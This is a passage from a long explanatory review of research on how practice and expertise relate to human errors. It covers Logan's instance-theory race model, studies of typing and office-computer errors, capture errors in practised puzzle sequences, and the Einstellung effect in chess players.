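The ratio of slips to mistakes also depends on whether errors are counted before or after people catch their own. Reason judged that people usually detect skill-based errors quickly but often need someone else to point out a mistake. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he added that even after finding a possible mistake, people may go on debating whether it was one. *Human Error Types* reports that people detect 86 per cent of their own skill-based errors on average, which would leave the expert in the example with about 0.4 undetected slips. If the expert noticed half of the 0.8 mistakes, 0.4 mistakes would also remain. An observer who recorded every error would then count more than three slips for every mistake, while an investigator who saw only the undetected errors would count about equal numbers.

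### A race between memory and reasoning

The American psychologist Gordon Logan proposed a way to calculate how much stronger a routine becomes with each repetition, which neither Rasmussen's levels nor GEMS provides. His 1988 paper, *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, begins with a familiar capture error, in which a driver taking a visiting scholar to dinner becomes absorbed in conversation and drives to the office instead of the restaurant.

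Logan was mainly interested in how practice makes people faster. He argued that practised people do a task in a different way, whereas many psychologists thought the task simply needed less attention. For example, a child first adds two numbers by counting, which is slow but reliable. After meeting the same sum many times, the child remembers the answer. The child can still count, perhaps no better than before, but no longer needs to.

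The theory assumes that attending to something is enough to store a memory of it, and that attending to it again is enough to bring back what the person has associated with it. It also assumes that each encounter leaves a separate memory, or instance, which records the person's goal, what they encountered, how they interpreted it and what response followed. This is similar to Haith and Krakauer's stored answer, except that a person who has solved a problem a hundred times has a hundred stored answers.

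When the problem comes up again, these memories race each other and the slower method of working out the answer. Whichever finishes first supplies the response. Practice adds more memories to the race, so at least one is more likely to finish unusually early, even though individual memories don't become faster.

Logan simulated such races on a computer. He gave the reasoning process an average time of 350, 400 or 450 milliseconds and each memory an average of either 400 or 500. Averaged over all the versions, reasoning finished first in only 21 per cent of races by the 16th presentation of a problem and 16 per cent by the 32nd. Even the 500-millisecond memories won 68 per cent of the time by the 16th presentation, although each was slower on average than any of the reasoning processes. People may therefore start to respond automatically within a single session, long before they become experts.

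In the simplest version of the theory, retrieval times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a memory that hasn't yet arrived is equally likely to arrive in each following moment. Let r be the rate at which a single memory arrives, n the number of memories, and T the time at which deliberate reasoning would produce its answer. The probability that one particular memory has not arrived by T is exp(−rT). If the memories arrive independently, the probability that none of the n has arrived is exp(−nrT). The habitual response therefore comes to mind before reasoning finishes with probability

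1 − exp(−nrT).

Suppose that rT is 0.01, so that a single memory has about a 1 per cent chance of arriving in time. The habitual response then comes first about 10 per cent of the time after 10 practice episodes, 63 per cent after 100 and 99 per cent after 500. Another 500 episodes can add less than one percentage point. On this model, overtraining would make little difference when the habitual response already comes first almost every time. It would matter more when reasoning is quick. If T were half as long, for instance, the habitual response would come first 39 per cent of the time after 100 episodes and 92 per cent after 500.

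These percentages assume that T is fixed, but in Logan's own formula the reasoning time also varies. If reasoning times follow an exponential distribution with average T, the habitual response finishes first with probability nrT/(1 + nrT), or 9, 50 and 83 per cent for the same three amounts of practice. More practice still favours the habit, but even after 500 episodes reasoning finishes first about one time in six.

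All this is an advantage when the habitual response is correct. In one of Logan's experiments, 24 people judged whether strings of four letters were English words. Some strings came back 16 times while others were always new. Between the first and last presentations, errors fell from 11 per cent to 4 on the repeated non-words and from 5 per cent to 3 on the repeated words. The error rate on new words was 8 per cent at both the beginning and the end. Logan did not test these differences statistically, but they give no sign that faster responding made people careless. However, the correct answer for each string never changed, so participants had no opportunity to make a capture error.

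### What the race calculation leaves out

The formula gives the probability that a habitual response comes to mind first, which is higher than the probability that the person acts on it. Logan argued that automatic behaviour remains under close control. People can retrieve an answer without intending to, but they can still reject it if it doesn't suit their goal. Skilled typists can often stop within a keystroke of noticing an error or hearing a signal to stop. Logan thought automatic behaviour might be slightly harder to control, but only because it leaves less time to intervene. Researchers have since tested this by limiting how long people have to prepare a response.

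Adding a check to the model can reverse its prediction. Suppose, using invented figures for checking, that after 100 episodes a person catches half of the inappropriate habitual responses before acting. The capture rate is then half of 63 per cent, or about 32 per cent. If the person catches 90 per cent of them by the 500th episode, the rate falls to about 10 per cent, even though the habit now comes to mind almost every time. A stronger habit therefore need not produce more errors. The result depends on whether practice improves checking faster than it strengthens the habit. The check is central to the explanation in GEMS, but GEMS gives no numbers for it, and the race calculation leaves it out.

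The calculation also leaves out the learning of exceptions, since each trip to the fish store should leave memories too. Suppose the driver reaches the junction with 200 memories of driving home and 10 of turning off, all equally quick to retrieve. About 95 per cent of the time, he would retrieve a memory of driving home first, so he would miss the turn-off on almost every errand. People make this mistake much less often than that, which suggests that something gives the relevant memories an advantage.

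Logan's assumption about goals could provide it. A stored episode includes what the person was trying to do, and in his theory people retrieve episodes when they meet the same thing with the same goal. A driver who still has the fish in mind at the junction should mainly recall earlier trips to the store. If the conversation has made him forget the errand, seeing the junction could bring back any trip that passed through it, and most of those ended at home. On this reading, practice determines which routine takes over when the driver forgets the errand, but has much less influence on whether he forgets it.

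Situations that are similar but not identical are harder for the theory to explain. Logan's version assumes that different stimuli leave entirely separate memories, and he acknowledged that he would have to change this assumption to explain the effects of similarity. As it stands, the theory can explain the driver's error, because the junction is the same on both trips, but not why someone takes out his own latchkey at a friend's door, as in James's example. Logan also did not use the theory to explain why Shiffrin and Schneider's participants performed poorly after the letters had swapped roles. He accepted that their attention went automatically to the old targets, but treated this as a separate effect of practice.

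In 1997 the psychologist Timothy Rickard reported evidence against the race itself. In two experiments, people practised artificial arithmetic problems and had switched completely from calculation to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Logan's theory required response times to follow the expected curve across the whole practice period, but they did so only within each method. Rickard proposed instead that limits on attention allow people to use only one method at a time, so they have to choose between remembering the answer and working it out.

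If Rickard is right, someone who has chosen to rely on memory is not also working out the answer in the background, so waiting would help only if the person used the time to start again and work it out. Practice beyond about the 60th exposure could make the habitual response faster, but it could hardly make people choose it more often, because they were already choosing it every time.

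## 1983 to 1993: the first counts of novice and expert errors

Reason and Logan explained how practice could cause errors, but neither counted how many errors beginners and experts make at the same task. Norman's research group in San Diego had begun to do this with typists. Typing suits the purpose because the text being copied shows what the typist meant to write, and a computer can record correct keystrokes as well as wrong ones. In *Studies of Typing from the LNR Typing Research Group* (Gentner, Grudin and colleagues, 1982), the group recalled that its members began by forwarding one another the errors in their own computer mail. Like earlier collections of slips, this one did not include a count of the opportunities for error, but the laboratory studies that followed did.

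### Novice and professional typists

*Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing* (1983), by Grudin, a member of the group, compared six professional typists with beginners from a local high school. The professionals copied magazine articles totaling about 60,000 characters. Grudin asked them to type fast and not worry about errors. Eight students copied text in the same way for an hour each week. He also marked a short exercise by about 70 students who were six weeks into their typing class and had known all the letters for two weeks.

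The professionals typed 61 to 90 words a minute with error rates of 0.4 to 1.9 per cent. The beginners typed about 20 words a minute with an error rate of 3.2 per cent, higher than that of any professional. But if the rates are per character, the beginners made about 3.2 errors a minute, and four of the six professionals made at least as many because they typed so much faster.

Grudin sorted the errors into substitutions (a wrong letter in place of the right one), insertions (an extra letter), omissions, transpositions (two neighbouring letters swapped) and others. He reported each type as a share of all errors. Multiplying those shares by the error rates gives a rough number of errors of each type per 10,000 characters.

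| Error type | Beginners | Professionals (average) | Professionals (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 240 | 17 | 4–35 |
| Insertion | 29 | 46 | 9–143 |
| Omission | 13 | 12 | 6–23 |
| Transposition | 13 | 6 | 2–11 |
| Other | 35 | 14 | 0–29 |
| All errors | 320 | 95 | 40–190 |

(The beginners' shares add up to 103 per cent in the original, so their column slightly exceeds its total.)

The professionals made fewer errors than the beginners almost entirely because they made fewer substitutions. Omissions were about as frequent in both groups. The professionals had a higher average rate of insertions, but one typist made over half of them, and the other five averaged 27 per 10,000 characters, close to the beginners' 29. Insertions therefore made up 9 per cent of the beginners' errors and almost half of the professionals', though the professionals were not clearly more likely to make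 one at any given keystroke.

It is harder to tell whether the beginners' substitutions were slips. Someone who has known the keyboard for two weeks may type *d* for *k* because they are unsure where *k* is, which would be a mistake rather than a slip. Grudin filmed some of the typing and found that fingers seldom missed the keys they were aiming for. When a typist wrongly struck a neighbouring key that belongs to a different finger, they had nearly always used the finger that belongs to that key (42 of 44 cases for beginners and 22 of 25 for professionals). The typist had apparently chosen the wrong finger before moving.

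Another 23 filmed errors involved the mirror-image key on the other side of the keyboard. In three of these, the beginner moved the correct finger to the correct key, withdrew it, and then hit the wrong key. That looks more like doubt than inattention. The large drop in substitutions probably reflects both fewer slips and fewer errors of knowledge.

### Which typing errors are capture errors

On film, the professionals' insertions were usually a single finger hitting two keys at once. One typist's right middle finger passed close to the *k* as her hand left the space bar and sometimes struck it, but only when the next letter was a *p*. Most of the insertions were not capture errors, because no other routine had replaced the one the typist intended.

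A few errors by professionals fit the definition better. One typist turned "Even experts" into "Even Experts", apparently repeating the capital from the previous word. Another typed "nevery gulp" for "never gulp" shortly after typing "everything". Both typists had just used the intruding sequence, so recent use explains the errors at least as well as years of practice. Grudin also suspected that familiar letter pairs were intruding when typists wrote "Ruch" for "Ruth". But *th* is more common than *ch*, so this is not a case of a stronger habit replacing a weaker one. He gave no rate of such errors for professionals or beginners, so his study cannot show whether professionals make more capture errors.

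Single letters provide better evidence. Grudin reanalysed 60,000 typing errors that D. D. Lessenberry had published in 1928, mostly or entirely from students. He compared letters whose keys are in mirror-image positions on the keyboard and allowed for how often each letter came up. In every pair, the more common letter was more likely to be typed in place of the rarer one than the reverse. The raw counts can obscure this. For example, the students typed *w* for *o* 122 times and *o* for *w* only 104 times, but they had far fewer chances to get *w* wrong. The same asymmetry had seemed to appear in the slip diaries, but without a count of opportunities to support it.

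Grudin's beginners showed the same pattern in nine of ten mirror-image pairs and 31 of 38 pairs of neighbouring keys. Among the professionals, the more common letter was more likely to replace the rarer one in 18 of 24 neighbouring pairs, but their 19 mirror-image errors showed no clear pattern. So frequent keystrokes replaced rare ones even in people who had been typing for only a few weeks. Capture errors this small seem to require a difference in strength between two actions, which can exist long before anyone is an expert. Grudin could not tell whether typists substituted the more common letters because they had used them more often or more recently.

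Familiar sequences also seemed to prevent errors. The letter *k* appeared in three words of the students' exercise, "stroking", "think" and "know". Students typed *d* for *k* 46 times, but only once in "know", where the error produced the odd beginning "dn".

A much larger modern study also found fewer errors among better typists. Pinet, Zielinski and colleagues (2022), in *Typing expertise in a large student population*, tested 1,301 French university students, nearly all without formal typing lessons. The most proficient third averaged 80 words a minute with errors of around 12 per cent, and the least proficient third averaged 54 words a minute with around 20 per cent. These figures include errors that the students corrected, so they are not directly comparable with Grudin's. Because the researchers grouped the students by speed and accuracy, the difference in errors is also partly a result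 of the grouping. The more proficient group did report more practice, typing 2.4 hours a day against 1.7.

### Errors in German offices

Office work offers more chances to form a wrong plan than copying text does, since a clerk may not know which command to use or what a program will do. A group of work psychologists in Germany observed such errors in offices. *Errors in working with office computers* (Zapf, Brodbeck and colleagues, 1992) reported a first test of the group's scheme for classifying them.

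Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992), in *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, observed 174 clerical workers from 12 companies during their normal work and asked them about their experience with computers. They defined expertise in three ways: years of computer work, number of programs known, and daily hours at the computer. Contrary to the common assumption, experts did not make fewer errors than novices, except for knowledge errors, but they spent less time handling their errors.

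This result fits the claim that slips make up a larger share of experts' errors, although some of the errors that did not become rarer may be misapplied rules rather than slips. Experts may have made about as many of these errors as novices did, and a comparison among 174 people can miss a modest difference in either direction. The result therefore doesn't establish that experts made more errors of any kind.

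An equal number of errors doesn't mean an equal error rate, since experienced clerks may do more work in the same time. They may also get the awkward cases, which would raise their count for reasons unrelated to habit. The newcomers' count could be biased downward if they ask a colleague before each unfamiliar step and so avoid errors they would otherwise have made.

The three definitions of expertise gave different results. A clerk who had spent three months using one program all day, for example, would be an expert by daily hours but a novice by the other two measures. A manager who had used several programs now and then for ten years would be the reverse. When Prümper and colleagues grouped the workers statistically, they found four groups that do not form a single scale from novice to expert: occasional users, frequent users, beginners and general users.

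These two people would also tend to make different capture errors. The full-time clerk has one very strong routine, which is likely to cause trouble when the program changes. The manager has several weaker routines and is more likely to use a command from one program in another.

In *Error handling in office work with computers*, Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues (1993) observed 198 clerical employees from 11 companies and seven small firms. They analysed 1,155 errors, about six per person, that two independent raters had classified in the same way. The employees spent roughly 10 per cent of their computer time dealing with errors. Most of the work was routine, yet in more than 11 per cent of cases people needed support such as a colleague, an advisory service, a menu or a manual. The help and time they needed varied with the type of error, and people who spent longer on errors tended to show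 more signs of emotional strain.

With handling times like these, two people can make the same number of errors and lose very different amounts of time. The experts' shorter handling times are therefore an advantage, even if they made no fewer errors. But handling an error includes diagnosing and repairing it, and an expert could do both faster without noticing the error any sooner.

### How skilled people catch their slips

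According to *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, people may notice an error from the action itself, from its outcome, or because something stops them from going on. Norman's driver, for example, might notice that he is making the wrong turn, find himself at home without fish, or meet a barrier across the road home. Diaries can help identify these ways of noticing errors, but they can't show what proportion of errors people catch because they leave out the unnoticed ones.

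Studying typists gets around this problem, because the computer records the errors they miss. Grudin cited earlier studies which found that typists notice most errors while typing, nearly always within a letter or two. He pointed out that catching errors this quickly can disguise what kind they are. A typist who begins a pair of letters too early and stops after the first leaves what looks like a single inserted letter. His counts of insertions may therefore include some larger intrusions that were cut short, and experts who stop quickly would produce more of these fragments.

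Experienced typists also seem to have more than one way of checking their work. In an experiment that Science News described in *The fingers don't lie*, Logan and his colleague Matthew Crump used a word processor that put errors into words skilled typists had typed correctly and repaired some of their real errors. The typists judged mostly by the screen. According to *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, they took the blame for the inserted errors and overlooked their own errors when these had been repaired. However, their typing slowed only after real errors, so some part of the control of movement had registered the error even when the typist denied making one.

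Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, found that typists can repair an error without being aware of it. Their participants typed about 75 words a minute on average and had around 20 years of experience. They heard a word of seven or eight letters, had 1.8 seconds to type it, and then reported whether they had made an error, including any they had corrected. Across two studies with nearly 15,000 errors in total, they reported 68 to 69 per cent of their errors. They pressed the backspace key on 29 per cent of error trials in one study and 37 per cent in the other. They reported no error on 19 per cent of these backspace trials in the first study and 10 per cent in the second. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because these unreported corrections were no more common in the middle of a word, where memory is usually weakest.

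Skilled typists correct some errors with very little effort, but under time pressure they fail to report nearly a third of their errors. The deadline and the uncommon words probably made that proportion higher than it would be in ordinary typing. These studies included no beginners, so it remains unclear how much practice improves detection in general. A series of experiments from 1993 tested whether practised people notice when a familiar routine has given them the wrong answer, a narrower question that matters more for capture.

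### When a practised sequence goes wrong unnoticed

*Errors in Skilled Performance*, a report by Woltz, of the University of Utah, and Michael Gardner, described a puzzle in which people reduce a four-digit number to one digit by combining its digits from left to right. If two digits are the same, they become that digit. If they differ by two, they become the number between them. If they are neighbours, such as 6 and 7, they become the next number in the sequence, 8. If they differ by more than two, only the second remains. To solve 9687, a person turns 9 and 6 into 6, then 6 and 8 into 7, and then 7 and 7 into 7. The rules can follow one another in 24 orders, and each participant practised only 12 of them.

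In the main comparison, 38 students solved 1,320 practice problems and another 34 solved 360. All of them then did 240 test problems, half of which used the rules in a new order. Each new order began with the same two rules as a practised one and differed only in the last, like Norman's routes to the fish store and home. Woltz and Gardner asked for complete accuracy and let participants press the space bar to retake any problem they thought they had got wrong. An error counted as unnoticed if the participant moved on without pressing the bar.

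Students generally made unnoticed errors on 4 to 6 per cent of problems, but the highly practised group made them on about 10 per cent of problems with the new orders. These students gave their unnoticed wrong answers as quickly as their correct ones, whereas the less practised students were much slower when they went wrong. This difference suggests that the highly practised students had completed a familiar sequence, while the others had tried to work out the answer and failed.

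This study comes much closer to counting capture errors than any of the typing or office studies. The participants knew the rules, the researchers knew how often a new order came up, and those with more practice had a higher error rate. The result supports the version of the claim that experts slip more only when a familiar setting calls for an unfamiliar action. Participants used the space bar imperfectly, and some in both groups admitted leaving errors uncorrected, but the results held when Woltz and Gardner removed the four who had left the most.

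They had already varied the amount of practice more finely with a simpler version of the puzzle, giving 667 US Air Force recruits between 24 and 192 practice problems. Recruits with more practice made more errors on new orders. In an earlier experiment of this kind, people made errors on about 20 per cent of problems with new orders, compared with 10 per cent at the start of training. Practice had made them worse than beginners at the changed task, as it had with Shiffrin and Schneider's reversed letters.

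The training may have contributed to this, because Woltz and Gardner encouraged people to speed up until they were getting about one problem in ten wrong. In another experiment, they gave 49 well-practised students some new orders that began like a practised one and others that began in an unfamiliar way. The students made about as many unnoticed errors on one kind of new order as on the other, and more on both than on the practised orders. Only the errors on orders with a familiar beginning were fast. Capture can explain those, but the slow errors on the other new orders need a different explanation, perhaps that the problems were unfamiliar.

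After more than a thousand practice problems, 24 of the students judged whether the order of rules in a problem was old or new. They were right only 52.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, so they had little chance of knowing when to be careful. In a pilot study, 13 highly practised students made fewer unnoticed errors when they also had to keep count of certain answers, contrary to what Reason's account would suggest, while nine moderately practised students made more. Woltz and Gardner thought the extra task had forced the highly practised group to give up its routine and work more deliberately, but the groups were too small for much confidence.

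### Why an unnoticed slip matters more

Suppose a person makes 100 slips, notices 95 at once and corrects each of those in two seconds. The corrections take a little over three minutes in total. If each of the other five later wastes half an hour, together they waste two and a half hours. Preventing one unnoticed slip would save more time than preventing all 95 noticed ones. The office studies suggest that an expert could make as many slips as a novice and lose much less time. The expert could still do worse on the few occasions when a practised sequence produces a plausible wrong answer.

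Detection also affects which errors reach the official record. In *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, Alexander (1998) analysed incident reports from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Most of the errors were lapses and mistakes, and air traffic controllers had caught the majority of these. Relatively few were slips. She suggested that pilots correct their slips before anything worth reporting happens, although the reports alone can't rule out that pilots make few slips.

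In one of her examples of a capture error, a pilot who is used to flying with a flight engineer turns round to give the engineer a task in an aircraft that doesn't carry one. The pilot would notice the error immediately on seeing the empty seat, and would have no reason to file a report. But a familiar but wrong instrument setting may look normal until a controller notices that the aircraft is at the wrong altitude.

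## 1989 to 2021: whether experts are more rigid than novices

Woltz and Gardner's students knew what to do but ran a practised sequence in the wrong place. Experts can also go wrong earlier, while deciding what to do. A chess player makes what Reason called a rule-based mistake if they announce a well-known checkmate as the quickest win when a quicker one exists.

Most research on whether experts are rigid concerns mistakes of this kind, so it doesn't directly show how often experts slip. It is still relevant to capture errors, because in both cases a familiar response takes the place of a better one and the person notices nothing wrong at the time. The two differ in the role of attention. Norman's driver misses his turn-off because he is busy talking, whereas a chess player can concentrate entirely on the board and still miss the better move.

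### Changing the rules

In 1989 the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg published experiments in which expert and novice bridge players played against a computer under altered rules. According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (2008), deep changes to the structure of the game gave the experts more trouble than the novices, while perceptual changes hurt the novices more. Renaming the suits, for example, would change only what players see, but a new rule about who leads to the next trick would upset plans that experts have learned to make. The experts still played the modified game better than the novices.

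Other accounts of the bridge work differ on which changes hurt experts' play. Kilov (2021), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, writes that experts suffered more than novices from any rule change, which would include perceptual ones. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) mentions a change to the bidding procedure. The result is hard to interpret because none of the three accounts gives the size of the experts' extra loss. Suppose the experts' score fell from 90 to 70 and the novices' from 50 to 45. The experts would have lost four times as much and would still be far ahead. Some of the difference in losses would arise because the change can't disrupt a bidding plan that a novice doesn't have.

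Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules creates a new game, at which bridge experts are not experts. This is a fair reply to the claim that experts are inflexible within their own field. It is less helpful for deciding whether practice misfires after a change, because old habits that cause errors are a problem even if the game is new. Governments also change the rules of jobs that people keep doing. In a 1991 study that Wiley describes, expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply a law they had just read that disqualified certain standard tax deductions. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, which reviews the same research, adds that students learned the new rules quickly and improved, while the rules interfered with the practitioners' reasoning. These experts seem to have done worse than novices in absolute terms, unlike the bridge experts.

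Similar reversals occur outside tax. In *Expert Decision making*, Helm, McCormick and Reyna describe a study in which medical students, residents and physicians chose between surgery and medical treatment in twelve invented cases. The more experienced doctors were swayed by whether a case gave the chance of survival or the chance of death, which made no significant difference to the students. Helm and colleagues think experts judge by the simple meaning of a case more than by its exact figures. This bias is acquired with experience, but it does not involve a routine taking over.

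Helm and colleagues also found that when written guidelines did not suit the patient, experienced emergency technicians gave fewer answers that matched the guidelines than novices did, but chose better care. Researchers who scored only agreement with the guidelines would have mistaken this good judgement for error. In another apparent case of experts doing worse, Hecht and Proffitt found in 1995 that waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than less experienced people at judging the water surface in a tilted container, but according to Bilalić and colleagues a better-controlled replication found the opposite.

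Kilov also cites professional baseball hitters who failed to hit pitches from the softball champion Jenny Finch, although she throws much more slowly than the pitchers they normally face. Skilled players of the video game Tetris were better than others at mentally rotating Tetris pieces but not at rotating other shapes. Kilov counts these results as evidence that expertise is brittle, but they show that it is narrow, which is a weaker claim. We could say that practice itself got in the way only if practicing baseball made someone worse at softball than a beginner.

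### The familiar mate and the shorter one

Chess allows a cleaner test, because the rules stay fixed and a player's rating gives an independent measure of skill. The rating scale has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so a player rated 2100 is three standard deviations above average.

Bilalić and colleagues showed chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was smothered mate, a five-move sequence that all young players learn, in which the player gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Luchins had to teach his students the misleading method for the water jars, but these players had known theirs for years. They had unlimited time and were asked to find the shortest win while thinking aloud.

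Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the position again with one black bishop on a different square. The change made smothered mate impossible but left the three-move mate intact. A group of weaker players saw only this altered position.

| Level | Average rating | Players | Found the short mate, familiar mate present | Found the short mate, familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 2554 | 6 | 100% | not needed |
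| International Master | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | not shown | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | 8 | not shown | 0% |

Every expert who had missed the three-move mate found it when the familiar mate was no longer possible, so lack of ability can't explain the failures. When the familiar mate was available, Masters did about as well as Class B players did when it wasn't. Bilalić and colleagues found a similar effect at each of the three levels below Grand Master, where the familiar mate reduced players' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. In an ordinary game, players that much weaker would have almost no chance against the stronger ones.

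Bilalić and colleagues also showed the original position to some players below Candidate Master. All of them missed the shorter mate, so weaker players did not cope better with the trap.

How rigid a group looks therefore depends on the measure. If rigidity is how much the familiar mate reduces a group's success at finding the short one, Candidate Masters were as rigid as possible, since all of them succeeded without the familiar mate and none did with it. Class C players lost nothing, because they couldn't find the short mate either way. Comparing only those two groups would suggest that skill increases rigidity, while comparing Candidate Masters with Grand Masters would suggest that skill reduces it.

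A second experiment used an easier position, and the problem shifted to weaker players. All the Candidate Masters found the best move despite a familiar alternative. Fewer than half of the Class C players did, although all of them could find it once the alternative was removed. Players seem to be most vulnerable when they are just good enough to find the better move. Weaker players would miss it even without the familiar move, and much stronger players think of it easily enough for it to compete with the familiar one.

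### Where the players were looking

The instructions told players to find the shortest win. Everyone noticed smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who didn't find one searched for a median of eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who did.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet then recorded the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters, as they report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar one and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. The original report, *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), concludes that the first idea affects which information a player attends to. Only five players took part, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. When the researchers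 told them that the short mate had been available all along, one refused to believe it and said, "It is a different problem; it must be."

This makes the chess mistake more like a slip than it first appears. The player announces the answer he intends to give, but he also intended to search the rest of the board, and his eyes went back to the familiar squares instead. The familiar mate slowed players even after it was no longer possible. Those who had already struggled with the original position took an average of 78 seconds to solve the altered one, while a comparable group who saw only the altered position took 37 seconds.

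Other strong players underestimated this effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve experts, who predicted that 74 per cent of Masters and 59 per cent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. Only 18 per cent of Masters and no Candidate Masters did. If experts underestimate the effect this badly in others, they are unlikely to know when to guard against it in themselves.

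Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared 17 experts with 17 novices (unrated club players). In one position the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. All 16 kept looking at the part of the board relevant to that move. The other nine experts gradually looked elsewhere and found one of the strongest moves. In three more positions the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, but a minority of the novices did.

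Experts and novices fell for the decent move equally often, but experts were better at avoiding the bad one. This compares only one position with three, but the pattern makes sense. Players have little reason to doubt a move that wins something, but they can see that a move loses a piece if they calculate a few moves ahead, which experts do better.

That protection fails when the flaw is hard to see. In one of Bilalić and colleagues' positions, the familiar move loses the game by force. Only 13 per cent of Candidate Masters found the right move, and a quarter of the International Masters and Grand Masters missed it. Strong-but-wrong errors in workplaces may often resemble this position more than Sheridan and Reingold's blunders, since the wrong action tends to look normal at the time.

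### How the strongest players resisted

All six Grand Masters found the three-move mate. Like everyone else, they saw the smothered mate first, then took a median of seven seconds to find the shorter one. In the second experiment, the positions were more like those in ordinary games, and players had five minutes to find the best move. Across the four harder positions, International Masters and Grand Masters found the best move 92 per cent of the time, Masters 69 per cent and Candidate Masters 35 per cent.

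The strongest group in that experiment saw the best move immediately half the time, without noticing the familiar one first. Candidate Masters did so 9 per cent of the time. When players did not see the best move immediately, the strongest were still more likely to find it on a second look. In the three positions that allow this comparison, they found it in 11 of 12 cases, and Candidate Masters found it in 11 of 32.

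A third, subtler experiment tested twelve specialists in one opening on three positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, one bishop stood on a different square, and the specialists knew that this ruled the plan out. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square but a knight had also moved, which made the plan good again. All twelve solved the first two positions. Four of the five Grand Masters solved the third, but none of the other seven players did. Most of the twelve mentioned the right plan, but most rejected it out of habit, because the bishop was still on the square that had ruled it out a few minutes earlier.

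These results come from very few Grand Masters. Bilalić and colleagues fitted a curve relating rating to success on the smothered-mate problem. On that curve, a player rated 2550 has only a 64 per cent chance of finding the shorter mate. If that were the true figure, six such players would all succeed about 7 per cent of the time (0.64 to the sixth power). Grand Masters are very probably less susceptible than Candidate Masters, but six successes are too few to show that they are immune.

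The studies also compare different people, not the same people before and after more training. Players who already think flexibly may be more likely to become Grand Masters. Age, early coaching or a taste for odd positions could also contribute.

Even if training is responsible, it may have taught specific patterns rather than general flexibility. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that Grand Masters have met the less familiar winning patterns more often and store them in finer detail. In their preferred account, players remember positions as groups of pieces that belong together, called chunks, which become larger and more specific with experience. A Candidate Master might recognise "queen and knight near a cornered king", while a Grand Master's chunk would also include which squares the king can still reach. The position then brings to mind the move that suits it. This would explain how someone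 can think of a rarer pattern before a common one. That is difficult to explain with Logan's race, where smothered mate ought to win because players have more memories of it.

The Grand Masters' results contradict the rule that more skill means more rigidity. The opposite rule is hard to reconcile with the results for the accountants and for the experts who chose the familiar move exactly as often as club players did. Rigidity seems to depend on whether practice has also strengthened the alternative. The commuter's thousandth drive home does nothing for his memory of the turn-off to the fish store, but a Grand Master's training keeps strengthening both the familiar move and its alternatives.

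### Entrenchment

In 2010 the management scholar Erik Dane argued that people's schemas for a field tend to become more stable as they gain expertise in it. He called a high degree of this stability cognitive entrenchment. Stable schemas make familiar work quick and reliable, but Dane expected them also to make experts fixate on known solutions, adapt poorly to new rules and produce fewer original ideas. He proposed two conditions that would prevent this: working in an environment that keeps changing, and regularly paying attention to matters outside the field.

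His argument is theoretical, and the chess results test it only loosely. They could count against it, because the rules of chess never change and Grand Masters give the game years of concentrated attention. They could also support it, because almost every game leads to positions the player has never seen. Bilalić and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast chess players with a musician who plays the same notes every time or a tennis player who keeps serving to the same spot. A chess player's favourite idea sometimes works, sometimes fails and sometimes turns out to be worse than an available alternative, whereas a commuter's usual route is right almost every day.

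If this is correct, the variety of practice could matter more than the amount, which would fit Shiffrin and Schneider's letter experiments. Given Dane's condition about a changing environment, we would also expect tax accountants to become less entrenched if the law changes every year.

### The case for continuing control

Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, rejects the idea that expertise is the last stage of becoming automatic. He accepts that description for everyday skills such as driving and typing, which people learn to do acceptably in perhaps 50 hours. After that, the skill takes little effort, people lose much of their ability to adjust it intentionally, and their performance levels off. Ericsson argues that future experts avoid this through deliberate practice, working to change particular aspects of their performance instead of repeating what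 they can already do. They "counteract automaticity" by building more complex mental representations of the task, which keeps them in control of it, while those who give up deliberate practice become prematurely automatic.

On this account, a person can have long experience without expertise. Ericsson cites research in which general physicians' diagnoses of heart sounds and X-rays became less accurate with years of experience after training ended. If a study classed the longest-serving doctors as experts, its experts would do worse, and someone might blame their skill, but Ericsson would say that they had stopped acquiring skill.

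The evidence that experts keep control is less decisive than the evidence that experience is not enough. When musicians try to repeat a performance exactly, experts vary less between renditions than weaker players do. Ericsson takes this as a sign of greater control, but a pianist who could play the piece in only one way would also vary little. Asking the musicians to change the phrasing on the second attempt would separate these explanations. Bilalić and colleagues give a better example from table tennis, where expert players can still adjust the bat during the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight.

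In a 2015 article on the perils of automaticity, John Toner, Barbara Montero and Aidan Moran used Reason's classification to argue that relying too much on automated procedures produces slips, lapses and mistakes in sport, dance and music. They deny that experts should or do perform automatically throughout, and hold that skilled performers have to move between automatic and conscious control as the situation demands.

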